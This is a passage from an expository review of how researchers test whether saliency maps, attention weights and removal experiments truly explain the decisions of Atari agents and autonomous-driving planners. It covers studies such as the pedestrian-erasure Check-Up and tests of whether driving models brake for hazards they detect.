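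Atrey and colleagues made claims testable by rewriting each one in the same three parts: the bright area on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what it does as a result. The tunnel claim becomes that the bricks are bright, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. If this is true, it should hold wherever the tunnel is, and moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright area with it.

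They tested whether the highlighted regions affect the decision by changing the state of the game. Their software, ToyBox, lets a tester set the position of every object before the game draws the frame as usual, so the altered frame contains no grey squares or blurred patches. They trained a convolutional network on Breakout and drew three kinds of map: gradient saliency maps, maps made by blurring one small region at a time, and maps made by covering whole objects with the background colour.

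The prediction failed. Moving the bricks to the left made the tunnel less bright, and moving them to the right made it brighter. The paddle was on the right, but also moving the paddle and ball to the far left did not restore the original pattern, and neither did mirroring the whole arrangement. The brightness in the original frame depended on where the tunnel was, so it is not evidence that the agent generally aims at tunnels.

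However, this test measured only the map, not how the agent moved the paddle. An agent that aimed only at tunnels on the right would look the same as one that had never learned to aim. To tell them apart, a tester would have to count how often the ball enters the tunnel at each tunnel position.

Their second experiment did measure behaviour. In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the maps often highlighted the displayed score, although the score has no bearing on where to go next. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed number in four ways while the agent played:

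- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They froze it for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The agent earned less after each change, usually because it died early, so the map had correctly pointed to the score as a shortcut the agent relied on. But the score stayed about as bright on the map after every change, however badly the agent played. With the object-covering maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. The score's brightness therefore gave almost no information about how much altering the score would harm the agent's play.

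The third claim came from watching the maps during play, where enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player. Atrey and colleagues checked 1,000 frames of unaltered play and found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its brightness, which was enough to contradict the claim. When they then moved the enemies closer and further away, the correlations stayed between −0.06 and 0.04.

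These experiments cover one network design and two games, and Atrey and colleagues chose which claims to test, so the results don't show how many of the 43 untested claims are false. They do show that a reasonable belief based on a map can be wrong. The team concludes that such maps are useful for exploration but poor as explanations.

### Do attention weights show what a planner reacts to?

Researchers in language processing had a similar dispute about attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights in text-processing networks often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that the alternative weights did badly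 on a simple diagnostic test. In their view, the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless for explanation.

In driving, the best early evidence for attention came from PlanT, a planner for simulated cars. Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022), in *PlanT*, gave it a list of nearby vehicles and pieces of the route, each with its position, size and direction. PlanT is a transformer, which uses attention weights to mix information between the entries in the list. To test whether the weights picked out important vehicles, the team let a separate rule-based driver see only the vehicle with the highest weight:

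| How they chose the one visible vehicle | Share of the normal driving score kept |
|---|---|
| Closest to the car | 29% |
| Removal test on a convolutional planner | 83% |
| PlanT's attention weights | 97% |

The attention ranking scores higher than the removal ranking here, but the two come from different planners, and the score measures how useful each ranking is to a third, rule-based driver. PlanT learned by imitating that driver, so its attention weights may well pick out the vehicle the driver would brake for, but this doesn't show that PlanT would brake for it.

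Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested the attention weights against the planner's behaviour in November 2026. They used PlanT 2.0, which Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, had extended with pedestrians, traffic lights and other objects. The planner still receives a list of objects and a simple road map instead of a camera image, so a tester can remove a car by deleting its entry, without having to fill a hole in an image. The results may not carry over to networks that have to find the car in an image first.

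### Removing each object from 80,000 scenes

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez generated more than 80,000 scenes in two simulated towns. For each scene they ran the planner once with all the objects, and then once more for each object with that object deleted. They recorded two changes. Δv is the change in planned speed, and ADE is the average distance between the points of the old planned path and the new one. The relevance of the object is

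R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m)

and they count the object as relevant if R is greater than 1. If deleting a slow car ahead raises the planned speed by 4 m/s and moves the path by 0.3 metres, R is the larger of 2 and 0.2, so the car is relevant. If deleting a parked van changes the speed by 1 m/s and the path by 0.6 metres, R is 0.5 and the van is not relevant.

The two thresholds account for slight changes in PlanT 2.0's output when the same objects are listed in a different order. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these differences and set each threshold so that 99% of them fell below it. The thresholds are quite coarse, since an object that slows the car by 7 km/h still counts as irrelevant. Networks that sample at random have another source of noise, which a later section covers.

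They then tried to identify the relevant objects from attention alone. PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight sets of attention weights each, so there are 64 weights between any object and any point of the plan. They compared three common ways of combining them:

- *Last* averages the weights in the final layer and ignores the others.
- *Sum* adds up all 64 weights, as the original PlanT paper did.
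- *Rollout* multiplies the layers' weights together, with an adjustment for information that skips a layer.

Sum and Rollout can rank objects differently. Without the adjustment, an object with weights of 0.3 and 0.3 in two layers has the same sum, 0.6, as an object with weights of 0.55 and 0.05. The products are 0.09 and about 0.03, so Rollout favours objects that get steady attention across layers.

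To decide how many objects to flag, the program ranks them from highest to lowest combined weight and divides each weight by the next. It stops at the first ratio above a threshold β and flags every object up to that point. With weights of 6, 5, 2 and 1.9, the ratios are 1.2, 2.5 and 1.05. With a β of 1.1, the program flags only the first object, and with a β of 2, it flags the first two. If no ratio exceeds β, it flags nothing.

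No method did well on both recall, the share of relevant objects that it flagged, and precision, the share of flagged objects that were relevant. Last was worst on both at every threshold. Sum had the higher recall of the other two, because it also picks up objects with strong attention in only a few places, and Rollout had the higher precision. The results for Sum varied with the type of road:

| Road | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object flagged | Precision, two objects flagged |
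|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, one lane each way | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Intersection, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

The recall figures use a β of 1.1 and the precision figures a β of 2.0, the best setting for each, so no single setting achieves both results.

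On a straight single-lane road, the only object likely to matter is the car in front, and attention nearly always flags it. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this comes from training, since the rule-based driver that PlanT 2.0 imitates sets its speed based on the car in front. But that car is often irrelevant, for example when it is moving away, so almost three quarters of the flags are false alarms. In one intersection scene, attention flagged a car ahead that was leaving the intersection and missed the car crossing the planned path, a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm.

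When two objects are relevant, part of the failure may come from the stopping rule. At a β of 1.1, a gap of just over 10% between the first and second objects is enough to make the program stop at one. Recall can then be at most 50%, and in these scenes it is just under that. A fairer test of the weights would check whether the two relevant objects ranked in the top two.

### Two cars that block the same turn

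Deleting one object at a time can miss objects that matter, as the same laboratory had pointed out a few months earlier. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car waiting to turn left while two other cars approach. Either approaching car is enough to make it wait, so removing only one doesn't change the decision, and the test finds both irrelevant, as with the two lane lines. If attention flagged these two cars, both flags would be false alarms by the November study's measure.

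One solution is to start from an empty road and add one object at a time. If two cars are approaching, each alone forces the waiting car to stop, so both count as relevant. But this method can miss an object that matters only in combination with another, such as a car in the next lane that prevents overtaking a slow car ahead. A tester can catch both kinds of case by also removing objects one at a time from the full scene.

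The June study also shows why human judgement is a poor substitute for these tests. In an earlier dataset, people had labelled a car that stops to give way at an intersection as important, but adding such a car to an empty road did not change the path planned by Autoware, an open-source driving system.

### Heat maps as a cheap first step

Heat maps are still useful because they can give a tester ideas about what to alter. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) trained some networks to copy an expert player from frames with added "hint pixels". For a control group, the hint pixels had random values. All the networks played at least as well as humans, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the heat maps showed a clear difference in all three games. The hint pixels were a small patch in a known place, which is the easiest kind of cue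 to find.

The Amidar maps were useful in the same way, because they raised the suspicion about the score that the experiment then confirmed. In Kim and Canny's work, the attention map reduced each image to a few blobs to cover, and about four in ten of them affected the network's output.

The time saved by using a heat map to choose which objects to test depends on the input. A single run of the planner produces the attention weights, whereas a removal test on 30 objects takes 31 runs. The original PlanT needed about 11 milliseconds per run, so the full test would take about a third of a second. That is too slow for every frame on the road but fast enough for an engineer investigating one odd decision afterwards. With a short list of objects, testing all of them makes more sense than trusting a heat map to choose. Lusvarghi and colleagues also trained a small model to predict the result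 of their test. It took 0.9 milliseconds per object on an ordinary processor, but it covers only one intersection.

A camera image has too many possible regions to test them all, but a heat map can suggest where to begin. The main risk is then that the map misses a region that matters, because nobody tests the regions it leaves dark. Gerstenecker and colleagues found some of PlanT 2.0's faults by editing scenes directly. When they moved roadworks to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved around them. When they removed the traffic cones and left only the warning sign, it did not react at all. The planner also used the car's own angle on the road as a cue. When the researchers turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees, as if it had begun to overtake, the planner planned to drive on at normal speed into oncoming traffic. A heat map of the surrounding objects cannot show that the planner relies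 on this angle.

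## What have removal tests found in recent driving systems?

Unlike PlanT 2.0, most recent driving systems work from camera images, so testers have to remove a car by covering it or painting it out. If such a system fails to react to a hazard in plain view, it may have missed the hazard, or it may have detected it and still planned as if the road were empty. A 2022 study looked at the first fault, and several tests from 2026 found signs of the second.

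### Detecting half a pedestrian

In *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022) tested a small YOLO network, a type of convolutional network that finds objects in an image and gives each detection a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained it on KITTI, a collection of street photographs taken from a car, and altered the 314 test images that showed pedestrians. In one version, a package covered each person's upper body, as if the person were carrying it. In another, a brick wall hid the legs.

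| Test images | Mean confidence | Images that lost their detection |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.844 | – |
| Wall over the legs | 0.81 | 1.0% |
| Package over the upper body | 0.704 | 8.3% |
| Turned grey | 0.816 | 14.3% |
| Turned grey, with package | 0.698 | 26.8% |

A detection counts as lost if it disappeared or its confidence fell by more than 0.5. By that measure, the head and shoulders mattered far more to this network than the legs, and colour mattered too. The mean confidence understates the damage, probably because it leaves out the pedestrians that the network no longer found. It fell by only 0.03 on the grey images, but if 14.3% of them had each lost more than 0.5, it should have fallen by at least 0.07.

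A package looks more natural than a grey square, but it also adds a new object to the scene. In one image, the network found the pedestrian only after the package covered part of the body. The test also used single photographs, while a system that processes video could use earlier frames in which the person was fully visible.

### Erasing a pedestrian from a real street

In *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues tested the planned path instead of the detection. In September 2026 they applied their Check-Up procedure to six released driving policies, networks that turn sensor input into a planned path. Three of the six are vision-language-action models, which process the camera images with a language model before they plan.

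The Check-Up erases one pedestrian from a recorded frame in four steps:

1. A program projects the pedestrian's position, which people had marked in 3D, onto the front camera image.
2. A segmentation network traces the person's outline there, and the program widens the outline by 9 pixels.
3. An image-repair network called LaMa fills the outline with plausible background. For the one policy that also uses lidar, the program deletes the laser points that fell on the pedestrian.
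4. A separate detector, which has no part in the driving, searches the edited image for the pedestrian.

The detector found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5% of the images where the pedestrian had been erased. To measure how much the repair itself disturbs a policy, the team also pasted repaired patches onto empty road. These patches changed the plans 5% to 17% as much as erasing a pedestrian did.

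Each policy plans 2.5 seconds of driving from the original frame and again from the same frame with the pedestrian erased. F, the average distance between the two plans, measures the pedestrian's effect. One policy generates its path from random noise, so the team fixed its random seed to give both plans the same noise. The next section explains why.

A distance in metres is hard to judge on its own, so the Check-Up also measures I, the average distance the plan moves when only the lighting changes. A program darkens the frame, removes most of its colour, and adds a blue tint and some noise. The detector still found the pedestrian in 89.9% of these images. The road and the people on it stay the same, so a good plan should hardly change. If erasing the pedestrian moves the plan by 0.3 metres and the lighting edit moves it by 1.2 metres, the ratio F/I is 0.25.

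On frames from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, the ratio was below 1 for all six policies, ranging from 0.23 to 0.47. With only the edits that the detector had confirmed, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.64. Three of the policies also planned to drive faster in the darkened scenes, by 12% to 37%, and their paths passed closer to the pedestrian.

### Fifteen cases of avoidance out of 787

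A plan can move a long way without moving away from the pedestrian. The Check-Up therefore counts a response as avoidance only if the plan moved by at least 0.5 metres and its average distance from the pedestrian's actual path increased by at least 0.5 metres. If there is a plan for the darkened frame, F must also exceed I.

The team applied this to 246 Singapore scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path, taken from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark built from recordings. Of the 1,476 cases across the six policies, 35 met all the conditions. The recorded car was standing still in most of these scenes, so staying still was usually the correct plan. To create cases that required a reaction, the team ran every scene twice more, setting the policies' speed input to 4 metres a second in one run and 8 in the other.

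They then kept only the 787 cases in which the policy, with the pedestrian erased, planned to pass within a metre of the pedestrian's real path. With the pedestrian back in view, the plan showed avoidance in 15 of these cases (1.9%), and the median gain in clearance was at most 0.03 metres.

Redundant cues mislead many removal tests but are not a problem here. With the pedestrian removed, the plan went into the pedestrian's path, so no backup cue had been keeping it away. A policy that uses the pedestrian should therefore have planned differently when the pedestrian was visible.

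The lighting comparison had almost no effect on this result. The team had not made darkened versions at 4 and 8 metres a second, so they could make the comparison only at the recorded speed, which supplied 53 of the 787 cases. Making it in every case could have lowered the count of 15 but not raised it.

The six policies differed widely in other ways. In the table, a collision means that the planned path touches the pedestrian's recorded path, whether or not the pedestrian was visible in the image:

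| Policy | Planned distance (human driver = 1) | Ratio F/I | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.23 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.23 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.23 | 40.5% | 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.44 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 11.2% | 11.2% |

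Showing the pedestrian changed the collision rate by less than four percentage points for every policy. Yang and colleagues conclude that collisions depend on how far a policy plans to drive, not on what it perceives. That fits DiffusionDrive, which rarely reaches the pedestrian because its plans are short, and SimLingo, whose plans are more than twice as long as the human driver's. It fits the other policies less well. AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 plan similar distances, but AutoVLA collides almost three times as often.

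At the recorded speed, SimLingo's plan moved in more scenes than the other five policies' plans combined, 32 times towards the pedestrian and 13 times away. DiffusionDrive reacted in few scenes but usually in the right direction. SimLingo was trained in a simulator, so its erratic reactions may be partly because it had not seen real photographs before.

### What the Check-Up leaves open

Recorded frames allow only one decision per scene, so the Check-Up can't detect whether a policy that plans too far at one moment would brake half a second later, when the pedestrian is closer. The tests at faster speeds also give the policy conflicting inputs, a speed of 8 metres a second and images mostly from a stationary car, which it would never meet together on the road. Among the 53 cases at the recorded speed, which don't have this conflict, the team found one case of avoidance. That is also 1.9%,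 but one case is very little evidence.

The lighting edit is a synthetic effect, not a photograph taken at night. It also alters every pixel, while erasing a pedestrian alters only a small area, which may account for some of the difference between F and I. A careful driver might also slow down in the dark, so the edit has some relevance to driving, but that doesn't justify speeding up, as some policies did.

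The detector still found some of the erased pedestrians, and filling in a person's outline can leave the shadow behind. These leftovers would make F too small, while the disturbance from the filling-in would make it too large. Neither effect looks big enough to explain a rate of 1.9%.

Before computing any results for Singapore, the team wrote down seven predictions based on 88 Boston frames, then tested them on 148 Singapore frames. Four held, including that the lighting edit would change every policy's output more than the pedestrian did. The exact values from Boston did not hold in Singapore. Fourteen frames were enough for the Check-Up to settle the lighting result for every policy, but the team estimates that establishing whether a policy responds to hazards at all can take more than a thousand.

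### Irrelevant objects that move the plan

A planner can also react to things that should not matter. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for such reactions in SparseDrive, a planner that represents each detected road user as a separate list of numbers. The test replaces one list with a neutral value, reruns the planner and measures how much the plan changes. A separate formula uses the road user's position, speed and type to estimate whether it could physically affect the car. If the formula rules this out but the plan still changes strongly, the reaction counts as spurious.

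On average, road users that could affect the car influenced the plan 9.5 times as much as those that could not. But in some frames, an irrelevant road user moved the plan as far as a relevant one did. When the program suppressed the irrelevant ones, the planner's standard error scores changed by less than 0.1 metres, so the fault would not have shown up in those scores. The formula for deciding which road users are relevant is open to dispute, because a cautious driver would react to a parked van beside the road that poses no physical threat but may hide a child.

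Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, used an image generator to erase objects one at a time from 210 nuScenes frames, then ran an earlier version of Alpamayo on the 3,062 edited images. Erasing a red traffic light moved the plan by 0.76 metres on average, and erasing a green one moved it by 0.23. This is sensible, but in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket.

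For these runs the team blanked every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image, so the network worked far from its normal conditions. Larger objects had more effect than small ones, perhaps partly because removing them repainted more of the picture. The order of importance also changed between random seeds, which the next section covers.

### Searching six cameras for what the plan depends on

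Erasing objects one by one tests only the things someone thought to treat as objects. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (May 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the Check-Up, instead divided the images from six cameras around the car into small regions of similar pixels. They pooled the regions from all six cameras and searched for the ones that determine the planned path.

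They score a set of regions S in two ways. If ŷ is the plan from the full images, then

keep-only(S) = −‖plan with only S visible − ŷ‖

remove-only(S) = ‖plan with S hidden − ŷ‖

The keep-only score is highest, at 0, when S alone reproduces the plan. The remove-only score is high when removing S changes the plan a lot. The search uses a weighted sum of the two scores.

The lane lines from an earlier section show why two scores are useful. Suppose the plan shifts by 2 metres when the network loses the lane. With equal weights, the scores are:

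| Region | Keep-only | Remove-only | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left line, if either line is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left line, if both are needed | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Empty background | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The remove-only score does not distinguish a line with a backup from empty background. The sum of the two scores is 2 higher for the line than for the background, whether or not the line has a backup. Because the sum is the same in both cases, as with Shapley values, a tester has to look at the two scores separately to find out whether the line has a backup.

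The greedy search tries every region, keeps the one that raises the sum most, then tries every remaining region alongside it, and so on. For 60 regions, this means scoring 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 sets. The team reduced this number with a coarse-to-fine search, which first ranks groups of neighbouring regions and then ranks the regions inside each group, treating all higher-ranked groups as already chosen. With ten groups of six, the first stage scores 55 sets and the second scores 21 for each group, or 265 in all.

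In tests on three planners, this method took about a fifth to a quarter as long as the full search. Its results were a little worse than the full search's but better than those of RISE, which uses random masks. It is still slow, taking about 3 minutes per moment of driving for the fastest planner and 21 minutes for the slowest.

### Can the map warn of a collision?

The team suspected that a plan is riskier when it depends on very little of what the cameras record. They summarised each attribution map with three numbers:

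- *Entropy* is −Σ p log p, where p is each pixel's share of the total attribution over all six images. It is low when a few pixels have most of the attribution.
- *Spatial variance* measures how far the attribution spreads from its centre within each image.
- *The Gini coefficient* measures how unevenly the six cameras share the attribution. It is 0 if they have equal shares and 0.83 if one camera has everything.

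They then fitted a formula that predicts from these three numbers whether the planned path would hit something in the recorded scene. They report its accuracy as AUROC, the probability that the formula gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen colliding plan than to a randomly chosen safe one. A coin toss would score 0.5. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of formula to three facts about the scene's content, namely how many objects were visible, how spread out they were and how unevenly they fell across the cameras:

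| Planner | Scene content only | Attribution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| UniAD | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GenAD | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The attribution statistics did clearly better than the scene-content controls, which scored between 0.55 and 0.64. The result held when the team fitted the formula on 80% of the scenes and tested it on the rest, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.78. With maps from RISE, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.73. Entropy was the best single statistic for BridgeAD and UniAD, and spatial variance was the best for GenAD, so a formula tuned to one planner may not suit another.

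An AUROC of 0.77 is useful for ranking plans but weak for deciding which ones to flag. The team also tested how well the formula could pick out the tenth of plans that strayed furthest from the human driver's path. When it flagged 10% of the plans, about 40% of those flagged were in that group, and it missed about 60% of the group.

The correlation also doesn't show that narrow dependence causes collisions. If a car is stopped close ahead, a sensible plan depends heavily on that one car, and the risk of hitting it is also high. The team tested ten further controls, including the car's speed and the number of objects within five metres, and reached the same conclusion. But they left out time to collision because it nearly restates the outcome, so the maps may partly reflect that something is near. The maps also come from images with most of the scene missing, unlike those the network was trained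 on.

### Plans that follow the car's own speed

A planner usually receives the car's speed as well as the images, and speed alone is very useful for predicting where the car will be in a few seconds. A car moving at 10 metres a second and already braking will probably be slower soon, whatever the reason for braking.

In August 2026, Löwens, Funke and Condurache tested how well a planner drives without seeing the current traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, they replaced the live images used by DrivoR, a camera-based planner, with stored information from earlier drives past the same place. This information can include the road layout and how busy the road usually is, but not the cars and people there now.

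| What the planner receives besides the car's own motion | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.9 | 11.6 |
| A detailed map | 86.6 | – |
| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 34.7 |
| Live cameras | 93.7 | 61.0 |

The planner with memories scored within three points of the planner with cameras on NAVSIM, which judges four seconds of driving from one recorded moment. If the human driver had already started to brake for a red light, the car's speed and acceleration indicated this. The memories were a poor substitute for cameras in Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark where every route starts from a standstill and lasts much longer, and the planner has to deal with the results of its own decisions.

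This experiment is more informative about the benchmarks than about DrivoR. The team retrained the planner to use memories, so its score shows what is possible without live images, not how the camera version uses them. The camera version may reach its score of 93.7 by reacting to traffic, but a high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that it does.

### Hazards that a network detects but does not brake for

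Cercola, Luo and colleagues (October 2026) asked in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* whether Alpamayo-1.5 relies on its cameras when it should stop. Alpamayo-1.5, one of the Check-Up's six policies, writes a short explanation before it plans the next 6.4 seconds.

Their main test used pairs of scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scene of each pair, a stationary obstacle stood in the car's lane 8 to 30 metres ahead. The other was identical but had no obstacle. Because the simulator draws both versions, removing the obstacle leaves no traces of image repair. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the space it occupied. At six new sites with a different layout and appearance, the figure was 65.0%.

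The team then trained a probe on the network's activations, and it detected obstacles almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, some of the planned paths ran into it. A probe was the right tool here because the question was whether the activations contained information about the obstacle. They did, so a failure to detect it can't explain the plans. Most of the plans at 8 metres slowed almost to a stop, but too late.

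Some of the 58.1% was unavoidable. When the team supplied the obstacle's exact position and used it to push the path towards stopping while the network was generating it, the share fell to 14.5%. All the remaining failures came from obstacles 8 metres away, where there was sometimes no room to stop. The team takes this as proof that the network can produce a safe plan but doesn't link the obstacle strongly enough to braking. The link does seem too weak, but the result is less convincing evidence of what the network can do by itself, because a strong enough push would shorten any path.

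The problem persisted when the car could keep driving and replan. In 24 simulated street scenes rebuilt from real recordings, the team placed a stationary car 40 metres ahead, and the share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five. Gentle braking would have been enough to avoid the collision. In a stricter version, a car already in the scene stopped at a place where it had really been. The network-driven car hit it in 13 of the 24 scenes where avoiding it required braking, although it slowed by about 2 metres a second.

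To find out what the plan followed instead, the team removed the inputs one at a time on 120 recorded clips. Removing the history of the car's own motion changed the planned distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Swapping the written explanation for another had the smallest effect. The cameras mattered much more for sideways movement.

The comparison of inputs is weaker evidence than it seems, because any planner needs to know its speed. A car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds at 10 metres a second and half that at 5, so removing the speed would change even a perfect driver's plan. The result from 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead also needs caution. The planned distance rose with the car's speed (a correlation of 0.65) and had no relation to the distance of the object (0.01), but most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb, for which nobody needed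 to brake. The paired scenes are much better evidence, because only the obstacle differed and the correct plan differed with it.

All the hazards in this work are artificial. Cercola and colleagues point out that recordings contain almost no cases of a car bearing down on a stationary obstacle in its lane, because human drivers avoid that situation. The shortage of such cases also helps explain how a network can train on human driving and do well on benchmarks without learning to brake in time.

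### Does the written explanation affect the driving?

A driving network's written explanation can change a lot while its planned motion barely changes, so a passenger who reads that the car will stop for a pedestrian may be wrong to assume that the pedestrian caused the stop. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped car sideways, 8 metres ahead, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

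In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, also from October 2026, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested the link between explanation and path in models of this type in two ways. The first test kept the images fixed and altered the model's explanation, for example by reversing its decision or inserting one from another scene. Because a model might react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. The second test erased the object named in the explanation and ran the model again, so that both the explanation and the path could change.

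Reversing or replacing the explanation moved the path only a little compared with blanking the cameras, and the team concludes that what these models write is only weakly connected to how they drive. The comparison is stronger evidence for Alpamayo-1.5, because Cercola and colleagues had found that even blanking its cameras has a fairly small effect on the planned distance.

For the second test, Manalu and colleagues compared three ways of erasing objects and had people rate the results. They chose the one that also removes shadows, reflections and glare. If the glow of an erased car's tail lights remains on the road, a model that still slows down may be responding to the glow.

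The test erases only the objects named in the model's explanation, so it can show that a stated reason has no effect on the path. It can't detect a cue, such as the car's speed, that affects the path but never appears in the explanation.

### Reacting to road users that no camera can see

Some networks react to things they could not detect on a real road. Developers often train driving networks in simulators that supply the exact position of every road user, including those behind buildings. A camera-based network may then learn to imitate driving that relies on this information.

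Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pictura*, built a simulator that draws a simple camera view for every car at every step. They used it to train a network called Alberti by having it drive among copies of itself. In July 2026 they compared Alberti with a privileged network that had the same training but received the exact positions.

Their program deleted one nearby road user at a time and measured how much this changed the probability of braking and the network's estimate of how well the drive would go. It made 88,000 deletions in 16 scenes and grouped them by how much of the road user was hidden from the camera. Alberti's reactions shrank as more of the road user was hidden and reached zero when nothing was visible. The privileged network also reacted to fully hidden road users.

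Deleting a completely hidden road user must have zero effect on Alberti's probabilities, because the images don't change. This result confirms that the simulator draws scenes as intended, but it isn't evidence of anything Alberti learned. The privileged network's result is more informative, because that network did not have to use the hidden road users and evidently did. A camera-based network that imitates it would copy reactions to road users that its images don't show.

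A second test does provide evidence about what Alberti learned. The team picked moments when the car was approaching a blind corner with an oncoming vehicle out of view. Each network took over from the same moment, while everyone else followed their recorded paths. Over hundreds of these paired runs, Alberti approached more slowly than the privileged network and was further from the hidden vehicle when it came into view. After that, both networks braked about equally hard. At similar corners with nobody hidden behind them, the privileged network sped up, while Alberti was as cautious as before.

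The empty corners are a good control, as they show that the privileged network's speed depended on whether a vehicle was there. They don't establish that Alberti slowed down because its view was blocked, since it may drive more slowly than the other network anyway. Comparing the two networks at corners with a clear view would settle that. Alberti also collided more often than the privileged network on the maps where both had trained, 6.0% against 4.3% in medium traffic. On street layouts from real recordings, which neither had trained on, it collided less often, 0.6% against 1.5%.

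Pictura's images consist of simple coloured boxes and lines, so an engineer would have to repeat the deletions on photographs to learn whether a network for real cars behaves the same way. Deleting a half-hidden pedestrian from a photograph means repainting part of it, which introduces the leftovers and disturbances that the Check-Up had to measure.

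## Can these methods explain a network whose output varies from run to run?

If a network plans a different path each time it receives the same image, part of the change measured in a removal test comes from run-to-run variation, not from removing the pedestrian. Testers can still measure the pedestrian's effect, but they have to compare many runs on the original image with many runs on the edited one. The result describes how the range of possible outputs depends on the image, but it can't explain why a particular run produced its output.

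### Four sources of variation

People call a network non-deterministic for four different reasons:

- *Random draws at run time.* Dropout switches off randomly chosen activations. It normally operates only during training, but engineers sometimes leave it on afterwards to see how much the output moves. A diffusion planner starts from a path made of random numbers and removes the noise step by step, guided by the camera image, so different starting numbers can lead to different paths.
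- *The order of arithmetic.* Graphics processors split long sums among many units and add the partial results in whatever order they arrive. They round after every addition, so the order matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't hold 100,000,001. Subtracting first gives 1.
- *Retraining.* Training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the images, so two networks with the same design and data end up different.
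- *Sharp reactions to tiny changes.* A fixed network may give quite different outputs for two video frames that look identical to a person. It seems erratic on the road, but it repeats its answer whenever it gets the same frame. The small shifts in PlanT 2.0's output also belong here, since they came from the order of the object list and not from chance.

PilotNet and similar steering networks have fixed weights and draw no random numbers. Such a network gives the same output for the same input every time it runs, as Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*. The order of arithmetic can still change the last digits. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in one operation of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks.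 A shift of that proportion would change a 4-degree steering angle by about a ten-thousandth of a degree. For PilotNet, the variation that matters comes from retraining and from small changes in the input that cause large changes in the output.

Diffusion planners such as DiffusionDrive have all four kinds of variation, and their random draws are part of the design. Alpamayo-1.5 also uses a diffusion stage to produce its path.

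Sharp reactions are the easiest kind to investigate with a map, because the two inputs differ. If a network steers 2 degrees left on one frame and 3 degrees right on the next, a tester can copy patches of the second frame into the first, one at a time, and record which ones change the steering angle. This is ordinary occlusion with the neighbouring frame as the fill-in.

### One image, two plans

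The output can be written as f(x, z), where x is the image and z is all the random numbers used in the run. If a planner given the same image passes a parked van on the left in one run and on the right in the next, the difference f(x, z₁) − f(x, z₂) comes entirely from z. A heat map attributes the output to parts of x, so it can't explain this difference. A tester can draw a separate map for each run, but any difference between the maps also comes from z.

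The image can still explain why the planner had two options. If the planner drives straight ahead in every run when the van is removed from the image, the van caused the swerve, though not the choice of side.

### Averaging over runs

The simplest way to map a varying output is to replace it with its average over N runs:

f̄(x) = (1/N) Σ f(x, z_i)

D(r) = f̄(x) − f̄(x with region r covered)

If f is 1 when the car brakes and 0 when it doesn't, f̄ is the probability of braking, and the map shows how much covering each region lowers that probability.

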